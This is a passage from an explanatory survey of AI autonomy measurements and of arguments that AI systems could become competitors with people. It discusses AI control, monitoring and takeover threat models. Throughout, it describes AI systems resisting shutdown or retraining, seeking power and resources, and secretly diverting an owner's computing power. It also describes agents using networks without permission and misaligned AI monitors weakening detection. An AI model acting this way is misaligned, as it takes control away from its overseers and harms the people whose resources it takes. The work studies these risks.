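| Leaves them out | About 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The problem affected other models too. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the scoring programs had passed. Applying NIST's definition requires knowing whether the system accomplished its mission, and an automatic check is no longer enough to establish that on the longest software tasks.

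METR has published no time horizon for any frontier model newer than Mythos Preview. Its current fit shows horizons doubling about every 129 days since 2023, but extending that trend to the models of October 2026 would only give a forecast. Nobody has a reliable figure for how long a software task the strongest current systems can complete alone.

### Capability and permission

METR's figures measure capability, because its staff let the agent try the tasks. Organisations often decide what an agent is permitted to do at work on grounds other than capability. *Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, a US Department of Defense guide to using AI in software development, recommends giving agents only the access they need. An agent might be allowed to propose a change to a program but not to merge it into the official version. A team could also keep people in control of the code that checks users'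 identities while several agents coordinate its software releases. The guide bases such choices on how much harm a mistake could do and how well people can oversee the work, so a more capable model would not by itself justify looser rules.

Many classifications of autonomy rank systems by how much they are allowed to do without a person. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer, and the Pentagon sorts weapons largely by whether a person selects the targets.

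In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to determine what a system is permitted to do from its code, without running it. They examined ten applications connected to AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building AI agents. Three researchers scored each one on five features: what actions the system can take, how isolated its environment is, how freely its agents interact, when it must consult a person, and how well people can see what it is doing. Eight of the ten applications got the highest score for actions because they let agents run any code. Seven got the highest score for never having to consult the user.

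The method is cheap and safe, but it is a poor guide to what a system will achieve. In the same permissive application, a weak language model would get the same score as a strong one. The researchers agreed fairly well on scores overall, but much less on the score for actions. They also found that code alone could not settle how to compare some agents. For example, one agent might need approval only after trying several ways to find information, and another after every mouse click. Which is more autonomous may depend on the kind of action the person is approving.

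### How much autonomy people give a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) examined what happens when people use agents for their own work. It drew on whole sessions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could see each action in that sample only in isolation. To protect privacy, it had Claude classify the records instead of having people read them.

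Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may be due to an influx of new users and the end of the holidays, when people had been working on hobby projects.

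The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that capability was not the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work. The change in how people supervised the agent supports this:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent may act without any approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
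| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Users who approve actions automatically also interrupt the agent more. Experienced users seem to let it run and step in when something goes wrong, while a user who checks every action beforehand has little reason to stop it halfway. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the shift to automatic approval may only reflect people learning where the setting is. Experienced users may also attempt harder jobs that need more correction.

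An agent also limits its own autonomy when it stops to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. A system that asks a useful question at the right moment scores lower on independence than one that guesses, though it may well do the job better. Anthropic warns that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

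Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all actions by the customers' agents. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent. Counting actions overstates the share of work such as programming, in which an agent may edit files hundreds of times to finish one job. About 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

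Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code, about 42 minutes, but cautions that the two are not directly comparable. METR's figure is how long a person would need for the task, while the turn length is how long the agent ran. METR's agents also worked without human interaction or real consequences, whereas Claude Code pauses for feedback and its users interrupt it.

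The difference in units could account for most of the gap. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent that worked six times as fast would finish a 289-minute task in 48 minutes, close to the longest turns that Anthropic recorded. It would also fail half the time on tasks of that length, which is a good reason for a user to check on it sooner. Anthropic has better evidence from its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These figures reflect both better models and changes in how people worked, and they come from a company measuring its own product. Anthropic's data also ends in early 2026, so it doesn't cover how much freedom people give the stronger models released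 since.

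## What makes an AI system and people competitors

Two parties compete when they can want different outcomes, each affects what the other gets, and something they both want is limited. Two farmers who draw water from the same stream compete in a dry summer. They would stop competing if heavy rain filled the stream, if one dug a separate well, or if they merged their farms and shared the harvest.

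The same conditions apply to people and AI systems. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) treats people and AI as two sides of a bargain only if the first two conditions hold, and then gives them a fixed stock of resources to divide. Like Dennett, Mohseni infers preferences from behaviour alone.

### Contests between people

Suppose a publisher replaces its translators with a translation program. The publisher's budget is limited, and the program reduces what the translators earn. But only the publisher has a preference about who gets the money. If it shared its savings with the translators, much of the conflict would disappear without any change to the program. A substitute like this meets the second and third conditions, but it is the owner who has the preference that the first condition requires.

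An AI system that opposes someone on another person's behalf looks more like a competitor, because it may act as though it is trying to win. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (Yang and Zhai, 2025) gives the example of people who use AI agents to get tickets for a popular event. If two fans send their agents after the last seat, only one agent can succeed. But if one fan decides to stay home, she can call off her agent, which ends the contest. Yang and Zhai conclude that conflict between such agents reflects conflict between the people they serve, and extend this to corporate bidding and international negotiations.

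Mohseni treats AI that remains a tool in the same way, with whoever controls it as the other party. The contest is no less harsh as a result. A translator can still lose her income to a company with better software, but the decision she needs to change is the company's.

### AI that serves and AI that survives

Yang and Zhai contrast two designs for AI agents. In the first, the agent is an asset of its owner, who decides when it runs, how much energy it gets and when to scrap it. In the second, the agent's objective is its own survival. It acquires energy, improves itself and holds its own resources, and it may compete with people for computing power, economic opportunities and the authority to make decisions. The second kind of agent would itself be a rival, and would meet all three conditions without an owner.

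They illustrate the difference with a city deciding whether to clear a green space for a large charging station. Residents care about the air they breathe, but an AI agent doesn't breathe, and more places to charge could let it operate more freely. An agent built to promote human welfare would weigh the long-term benefits to people, while one built to promote its own operation would have a reason to want the station whatever the residents thought.

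Yang and Zhai expect survival-driven agents to remain uncommon because such agents are risky and have little economic use. They offer no data for this judgement about what people will choose to build. The judgement is less reassuring because they also expect demand for more autonomous, self-improving systems to push AI towards objectives based on its own needs.

An ordinary AI agent can also do things its owner doesn't want. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that an agent's goals come from its training, its instructions, the user's request and its accumulated memories, and that nobody fully controls the mixture. They imagine a householder in 2030 who accepts an AI's offer to speed up her internet connection. A swarm of agents does this partly by using nearby networks without permission, including a defence contractor's, although she would not have endorsed that.

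Arbel and colleagues want the law to trace every AI action to a responsible person, and also to give the AI itself something to lose. They propose a type of company that people own and AI systems run. If the company caused harm, it might have to pay damages out of money its AI managers would otherwise have used for their own goals. These managers would fall between opponents acting on someone's behalf and rivals in their own right.

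### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, model a contest between people and an AI whose goals partly conflict with people's goals. They assume the AI can reason strategically and has moderate power, enough to have some chance of escaping human control but not enough to be sure of winning.

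The law treats such a system as property, so its owner may delete or reprogram it. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would prefer a replacement that shares 80%. The existing AI cannot achieve its goals once the company has replaced it, which gives it a reason to resist. In the model, each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair:

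| | People attack | People ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

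Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order depends on assuming that the winner gains resources the loser would have used, that fighting destroys some of what there is to win, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation, such as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects peace from the other. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape, so a remedy that works there is worth having. That reasoning gives much less support to the claim that people and AI will actually end up in a prisoner's dilemma.

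Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, since it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted helps only with some payoffs. Suppose this right gives an obedient AI 1,500 and gives people 3,500 when they make it work for them. Both sides do better this way, since the AI would get 1,000 by fighting and people would get 3,000 by ignoring an obedient AI. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share. The AI still needs at least 1,000 to prefer obeying, which leaves people with at most 2,999, less than they would get by ignoring it.

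### Trade as a way out

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because the winner of an all-out conflict would leave no court to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small deal, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for designing a vaccine. Property rights would let the AI keep what it earned, and the right to sue would protect it from people who would rather threaten it than pay it.

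In their model, each completed deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals each side has 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Both sides then do better by continuing to trade.

But mutual attack remains stable too. A party that is sure the other will attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so peace also depends on what each side expects the other to do.

The number of deals can matter less than how likely trade is to continue. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which would make later deals count for less, and write that including it would generally just mean more deals are needed. But if each deal is worth 3 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the last, the expected value of trading forever is 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000. More deals cannot raise that value, so exceeding 5,000 would require deals worth more than 5 each.

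Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. In one randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The result supports the general idea, but Israelis and Palestinians are both human and have broadly similar abilities, whereas the difficult case is an AI that can do everything people can.

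Even then, people might have something to sell because of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can earn £1,000 an hour designing drugs, and its paperwork would take it an hour. It gains by paying a person £50 to do the paperwork, even if the person takes all day. This works only while the AI's time is scarce. Salib and Goldstein admit that if human labour lost its value, the AI's best strategy would again be to seize what people have. They also set aside the most powerful systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and might face no risk in attacking.

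### How much people gain from being needed

Mohseni asks what people would get from a peaceful bargain as AI comes to need them less, and compares it with what they had before AI. The model divides one unit of resources between people and AI, using these quantities:

- ***x*** is the share that people get. The AI gets 1 − *x*.
- ***s*** is how productive resources are in human hands. It was 1 before AI, and AI raises it.
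- **θ** is the AI's independence, meaning the fraction of its full productivity that it keeps without people's help. At 0 it depends on them completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them.
- **x̄** is the smallest share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If people get less, the AI has to manage without them.
- **α** is the AI's alignment, the weight it gives to human welfare compared with its own goal. It runs from 0 to 1.

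For calculations, Mohseni uses this formula:

*human welfare = 1 − e^(−sx)*

Before AI, people had all the resources and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. They reach that level again when *sx* equals 1, so they need a share of 1/*s*. If AI makes resources four times as productive, people need only a quarter of them to be as well off as before.

Now suppose the AI gives human welfare no weight at all, so α is 0. Trade can benefit both sides only under certain conditions:

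1. Without people, the AI keeps all the resources but produces only θ of its full output.
2. If it leaves people a share *x* of at least x̄, it works at full productivity with the remaining 1 − *x*.
3. The AI therefore gains from the arrangement only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, or *x* is less than 1 − θ.
4. People gain compared with the time before AI only if *x* is greater than 1/*s*.
5. A share that satisfies all these conditions exists only if **θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/*s*)**.

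With *s* = 4 and x̄ = 0.1, people need more than a quarter of the resources, so the limit on θ is 0.75:

| AI's independence (θ) | Most it could give up without loss | Human welfare at that share (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1 | Nothing | 0 |

The limit does not depend on the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources, because doubling capability doubles what the AI produces both with people and without them. A very capable AI could therefore have good reason to trade with people if it still needed them to run power stations, while a weaker AI would have no reason to trade if it needed nobody.

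The limit still applies when people have a comparative advantage. They add something, so θ is below 1, but what they add must be worth more to the AI than the share of resources they need. Similarly, contract rights support trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the rules. More productive resources raise the limit on θ. If *s* rises to 10, for example, people need only a tenth of the resources and the limit is 0.9.

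### What each side can do if there is no deal

Even if a deal could benefit both sides, people may not get good terms. In bargaining theory, each party can count on only what it would have if the talks failed. For people, that could be less than they had before AI, since they might lose a war or lose land and energy to an AI that outbids them. Mohseni uses δ, the cost of conflict for people, to denote the fraction of their earlier welfare that they would lose.

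Suppose δ is one half, *s* and x̄ are as before, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. The AI depends on people completely, so it has to leave them a tenth of the resources, but it doesn't have to leave them more. Human welfare is then 0.33, about half its earlier level, although the deal is peaceful and people would be slightly worse off refusing it.

Mohseni tested how often this matters by sampling 16,384 combinations of values for the model's parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3% of them, but bargaining without any alignment produced one in only 36.8%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni sampled and are not real-world probabilities.

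People can also harm the AI. Mohseni measures this harm as a fraction, γ, of the AI's full potential output, and the share the AI will accept leaving to people can rise by up to γ. If the AI needs nobody and *s* is 4, people must be able to threaten more than a quarter of its output to keep their earlier welfare. The AI would be better off if people did not exist, so people would be relying on deterrence and no longer on mutual benefit. Deterrence weakens over time if the AI's output grows faster than the damage people can do.

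Bargaining power may also be very unequal among people. If several identical groups can supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A group that controls something the AI cannot get elsewhere, such as its chips, can hold out for more. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls such an input and stays above its earlier welfare without any alignment until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to stay above theirs when θ is only 0.5. This gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and would lose more from conflict. Some people could therefore still compete with others even if the AI were a rival in its own right.

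### Alignment and selection

Once the AI needs nobody and people cannot threaten it, only alignment can keep people above their earlier welfare. With *s* = 4, they need a quarter of the resources to maintain that welfare, and a more capable AI gives up more of its own goal by leaving them that quarter. Mohseni proves that alignment, α, must be at least 0.80 if capability is 10 in the model's units, and at least 0.997 if capability is 1,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures the AI's goal against human welfare, but under any fixed choice of units, the requirement approaches perfect alignment as capability grows.

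Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's goals are insatiable, meaning that the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to what people get from them. Almost any open-ended goal benefits from more resources, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds, but some goals are limited. An AI whose only goal was to keep one building warm would gain nothing from a second power station. Near-perfect alignment would also be unnecessary if human productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability.

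Alignment also has to last across the many copies and versions of AI systems. Mohseni assumes that versions which keep more resources spread faster. An aligned version that leaves people a quarter of its resources then spreads more slowly than a misaligned one that leaves them nothing, unless something penalises the misaligned version. Monitors might penalise it, developers might retire it, or customers might abandon it.

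The misaligned version spreads if its expected loss is smaller than the share that the aligned version gives away, which is 25% here. Suppose monitors catch the misaligned version half the time and take 40% of its resources when they do. Its expected loss is then 20%, so it spreads. If the monitors take 60%, its expected loss is 30% and it dies out.

If the monitors are AI systems, misaligned versions weaken detection as they spread. If the expected loss is 50% while misaligned versions are rare, the tipping point is a population share of 1 − 0.25/0.5, or one half. Below that share misaligned versions disappear, and above it they take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch.

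### What the model proves and what it assumes

Within the model, Mohseni proves the minimum level of alignment, the condition for misaligned versions to spread, and the limit on θ. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become independent of people, that the damage people can do will shrink relative to AI's output, that AI will gain bargaining power, and that people will lose more from conflict over time. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only people can do, θ might never come near the limit.

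Mohseni doesn't estimate θ for today's systems, but suggests tracking how much AI still depends on people for what it needs, such as labour, chips and power. That would be more useful for predicting competition than another capability score, because a system can become much better at its work without becoming any less dependent on people.

Most of the results also treat all AI systems as a single party. If AIs competed with each other to work with people, the human share would rise, but only up to 1 − θ, the most that people's help is worth.

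### Whether an AI that needs nobody would harm people

Matthew Barnett thinks independence also removes a reason for conflict. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) supports legal rights for AI systems on grounds similar to Salib and Goldstein's. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett argues that as people become less important to the economy, harming them becomes easier for AI but also less worthwhile. He compares their position to that of hunter-gatherers today, who almost never get in the way of anyone else's goals, so other people have no reason to fight them. If hunter-gatherers controlled the world's major governments, their opponents might have a reason to fight them.

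Barnett considers the objection that people might be more like wild animals, which lose their forests to builders who mean them no harm. He gives three reasons to expect a better outcome. People can negotiate and make agreements. AI systems might adopt norms that protect less capable agents, because more advanced systems will one day surpass them too. And people might enhance their own abilities to keep up. He believes that even in less than ideal outcomes, people would be no worse off than if AI had never existed and could have something like a comfortable retirement. He says he has not fully defended this view.

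Steven Byrnes, who debates Barnett there, doubts that such norms would hold. Most people value their society's norms as ends in themselves and will punish violators even against their own interests. Byrnes sees no reason to expect this of AI systems, which might agree among themselves to take what people own. People could try to buy them off, but would have less and less to offer.

Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's argument. If an AI can get everything it wants without taking anything from people, then people lose nothing when bargaining fails, so δ is zero and their welfare stays at its earlier level. Trade would no longer protect people, but they wouldn't need it to. The dispute is therefore about the third condition for competition, whether the AI and people still want the same limited things.

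Barnett's example of hunter-gatherers shows that a powerful group may have no reason to attack a weak one. But farmers took much of the land hunter-gatherers once used, and they could want it without seeing its inhabitants as a threat. Being able to negotiate helps only if the other side gains from an agreement or fears the consequences of breaking it. An AI with modest needs might well leave people alone, but one with open-ended goals would have a use for the land and energy people need to live, and could outbid them.

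## The argument that goal-directed systems become rivals unprompted

Barnett and Mohseni leave open whether an AI that no longer needed people would still want what they need. An older argument holds that it probably would, even if nobody built it to compete and its own goal looked harmless. The argument has four premises:

1. Capable AI systems will pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals will differ from what people want.
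3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to stop the work.
4. Capable systems will act accordingly, and strongly enough to come into conflict with people.

People need many of the same resources and want to be able to switch a system off. If all four premises are true, some AI systems will compete with people, as rivals in their own right, for resources and control over shutdown.

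### The chess robot and the digits of pi

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so if it can foresee this, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. More computing power would improve its play, so it also has a reason to acquire more, even at others' expense. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) adds that a system would also protect its goal. For example, a machine that values books has every reason to resist a change that would make it burn them.

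In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so a system far more intelligent than people might value only calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

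An agent may keep acquiring resources even if its goal is limited. Bostrom imagines a system that only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can run more tests to be surer that it succeeded, and it will keep gathering equipment for those tests as long as its goal gives it no reason to stop. By the same reasoning, an AI whose only goal was to keep one building warm would have a use for a backup power station.

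Bostrom qualifies these claims. An agent has this kind of reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future, and software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve one copy over another. Extra resources may not be worth the effort of acquiring them for an agent that lacks advanced technology or has equally powerful rivals. The reason to acquire resources without limit is clearest for a superintelligence that nobody can seriously oppose.

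### A theorem about staying switched on

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) give the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They use the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions that lists the states a system can be in and the moves between them. A reward function scores each state. A policy is a rule for choosing moves, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function and ask how often a given move is optimal.

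Suppose a system has two choices. One switches it off permanently. The other lets it pick any of three end states and stay there. The system maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the end state matters. Now distribute the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 among the four end states, counting "off" as one of them:

1. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this.
2. In 6 of them, the top reward goes to being off, so switching off is optimal.
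3. In the other 18, the top reward lies behind the second choice, so staying on is optimal.
4. If all the arrangements are equally likely, staying on is optimal with probability 18/24, or 3/4.

None of these rewards is for survival itself. Staying on is optimal more often because it leads to more of the outcomes that could be best. If staying on led to 999 end states, switching off would be optimal for only one reward in a thousand.

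The theorem doesn't require equal probabilities. If being off is best under one arrangement of rewards, swapping the off state's reward with that of another end state makes staying on best. Every arrangement that favours switching off therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so staying on is optimal for at least half of the arrangements, whatever the rewards are. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise the minimum to three-quarters for a small environment with four states in which a system can remain, one of them shutdown. They add that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

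Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by the best reward a system can get from its current state, averaged over many reward functions. If the reward for each end state is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that can reach only one end state gets 1/2 on average. A system that can choose between two gets 2/3, and one that can choose among three gets 3/4.

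More options therefore mean more power, but the move that gives more power isn't always optimal. In a counterexample from the same paper, one route can reach three end states, while another can reach only two of them but avoids a detour. The best of the three is among those two with probability 2/3, so the route that gives less power is optimal twice as often as the other.

### What the theorem assumes

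The mathematics applies to optimal behaviour in environments with a finite number of states, where the system always knows which state it is in. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks seldom meet these conditions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies, which need not be optimal.

The result about shutdown also depends on how much the system values later rewards. A system that values only the reward at its next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for the first state on the other path. If the rewards are random, each is equally likely to be higher. The later end states make no difference, so the probability that the system avoids shutdown falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

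Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting a system's behaviour by counting the states each choice leaves open. He replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave. Suppose Dreamland contains nine end states, each a different way of counting sheep, and the other choice still leads to three. By the same arithmetic, entering Dreamland is optimal with probability 9/12. Designers could then make AI safe just by adding enough harmless states. If a sensible system would instead treat all nine states alike, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour.

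The 3/4 figure depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes, which is a good reason not to use it as a forecast. Still, a working system can usually bring about more outcomes that matter to its goals than one that is off.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal systems tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they do not claim to have proved that advanced AI will seek power over people. They say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

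### Whether capable systems must pursue goals

Omohundro supports the first premise with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for each trip and never ending up better off. He argues that a system can avoid such losses only by acting as though it gave each outcome a numerical value and chose the action with the highest expected value. He expects self-improving systems to remove their own inconsistencies and so come to pursue goals in this strict sense.

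In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents who don't maximise expected value are liable to follow a strategy when a clearly better one is available. An agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything. Suppose a traveller cannot rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, and still cannot when the Rome trip includes a free dinner. No single set of numerical values fits her attitudes. She might swap Rome with dinner for Oslo, then Oslo for Rome without dinner, and be worse off. She can prevent this without ranking Rome against Oslo, by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up.

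Bostrom also notes that an agent may lose little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker.

Defenders of coherence arguments reply that the arguments rely on a looser family of results, each connecting the avoidance of some kind of self-defeating choice with some kind of consistency. But consistency alone is weak support for the first premise, since a system can be consistent without aiming at anything beyond its next output. Better support is that companies train AI agents to carry out long tasks because customers will pay for this, although systems without goals of their own might do some of the same tasks.

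### Whether those goals will differ from people's

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis shows at most that a dangerous goal is possible. Such a goal might arise through either of two known faults in training. In reward misspecification, developers reward something slightly different from what they want. Thorstad describes a system rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes, which learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. One system learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

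Thorstad accepts that such faults will sometimes go unnoticed, but he sees no evidence that they will be serious enough to threaten people. For example, a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea has the wrong goals but is not a threat. He also argues that language models understand instructions much better than the simple systems in these examples. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

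This is weak evidence, because a system that gives the right answer to a hypothetical question may still act differently in the middle of a long task.

Thorstad argues more convincingly that trained systems are not random ones. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements of values that favour crime, without making crime much more likely. Similarly, training does not shuffle a system's values. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

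The theorem therefore can't give the probability that a trained system will resist shutdown. Counting might still be informative about behavior that training doesn't determine. If developers reward finished work and seldom interrupt the system during training, the training may not determine how it responds to interruption, which gets in the way of most tasks. Only experiments can show how much behavior training leaves undetermined.

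### From what is useful to what a system does

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the third premise by supposing that an agent's desires are random and working out which choices it would then tend to make. Even then, the agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires, and keep its options open. But Gallow argues, as Thorstad reports, that keeping its options open need not lead it to disempower people, since that might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow concludes that nobody can show that AI will seek power in a troubling way without assuming more about what it wants and how it works.

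A defender of the argument can add some of those assumptions. An agent whose goal takes years and a lot of energy has a reason to keep operating and to secure a supply of it. Companies have reasons to give AI systems such goals. The premise then covers fewer goals than Bostrom intended, but still many important ones.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Someone who gives up her goal of learning the piano is not failing to pursue it when she stops practising, because she no longer has that goal. One could reply that a system deciding whether to allow a change to its goal still has the old goal, and can foresee that it will achieve less of it after the change. Gallow's finding of a bias towards preserving desires supports this reply. Even if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, their argument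 covers only goal preservation, and a system could still have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because options can't always be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals. For example, control of a power station is more useful for some goals, and control of a newspaper for others. Instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Salib and Goldstein's AI, which has some chance of escaping human control, would fall somewhere between these two cases.

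The fourth premise requires more than power being useful. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI might likewise find power useful and still not seek it at people's expense. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point about countries. A state can seek power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

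Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will permanently disempower humanity, but rivalry requires much less than that. States that would never exterminate one another still compete hard for territory and trade. An AI that secretly kept some of its owner's computing power for its own purposes would be a rival even if it posed no danger to humanity. An AI that resisted shutdown would also be competing with humans over who controls it. Objections to the catastrophic version of the argument therefore don't rule out a milder one.

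### Competition without a hostile goal

Humans could also lose out to AI through natural selection, whatever goals the systems have. Dan Hendrycks makes this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection occurs wherever things vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. AI systems can meet these conditions when developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that customers adopt.

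*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same argument, calls a trait selfish if it increases AI's influence while reducing people's, even if the AI has no selfish motive. For example, an AI that helps people develop more intelligent successors behaves selfishly in this sense if those successors happen to be harder to understand, because people lose some control over them.

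Suppose two retailers use AI agents to buy stock. One has a manager approve every order, and the other lets its agent buy freely and offers lower prices as a result. If customers prefer the lower prices, the first retailer has to drop its approvals or lose business. People can end up with less control this way even though neither retailer wanted that and the agents had no goals of their own.

One can object that selection among AI systems resembles breeding more than evolution in the wild. People bred dogs to be friendly, and they could select AI systems for obedience. But breeders choose traits they can observe, and a firm under pressure from competitors may not be able to wait for its customers to notice a hidden fault. Selection can favour harmful behaviour or work against it, depending on whether the penalties outweigh the advantages, as in Mohseni's model.

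Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over society's main systems through incremental progress, without hostile AI or any single leap in capability. For example, a government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If its revenue came mainly from automated companies, that reason would weaken, and workers could no longer exert pressure by going on strike.

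*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which more capable AI is used more widely, displaces people from viable jobs, and eventually leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The paper classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. The AI systems on this path substitute for workers, so the contest may still be between people who own the systems and people who don't.

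Each step could fail. Displaced workers might still own shares, receive public payments and vote, much as pensioners have income and political influence without a job. But people would have to keep control of the institutions that pensions and votes depend on. Kulveit and colleagues do not consider the outcome inevitable, but they think preventing it will take substantial effort, including regulation and international coordination.

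*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Evidence that people are losing jobs to AI would therefore not establish the whole path without evidence that they are also losing their ability to change course.

### Which premises are conceptual and which are empirical

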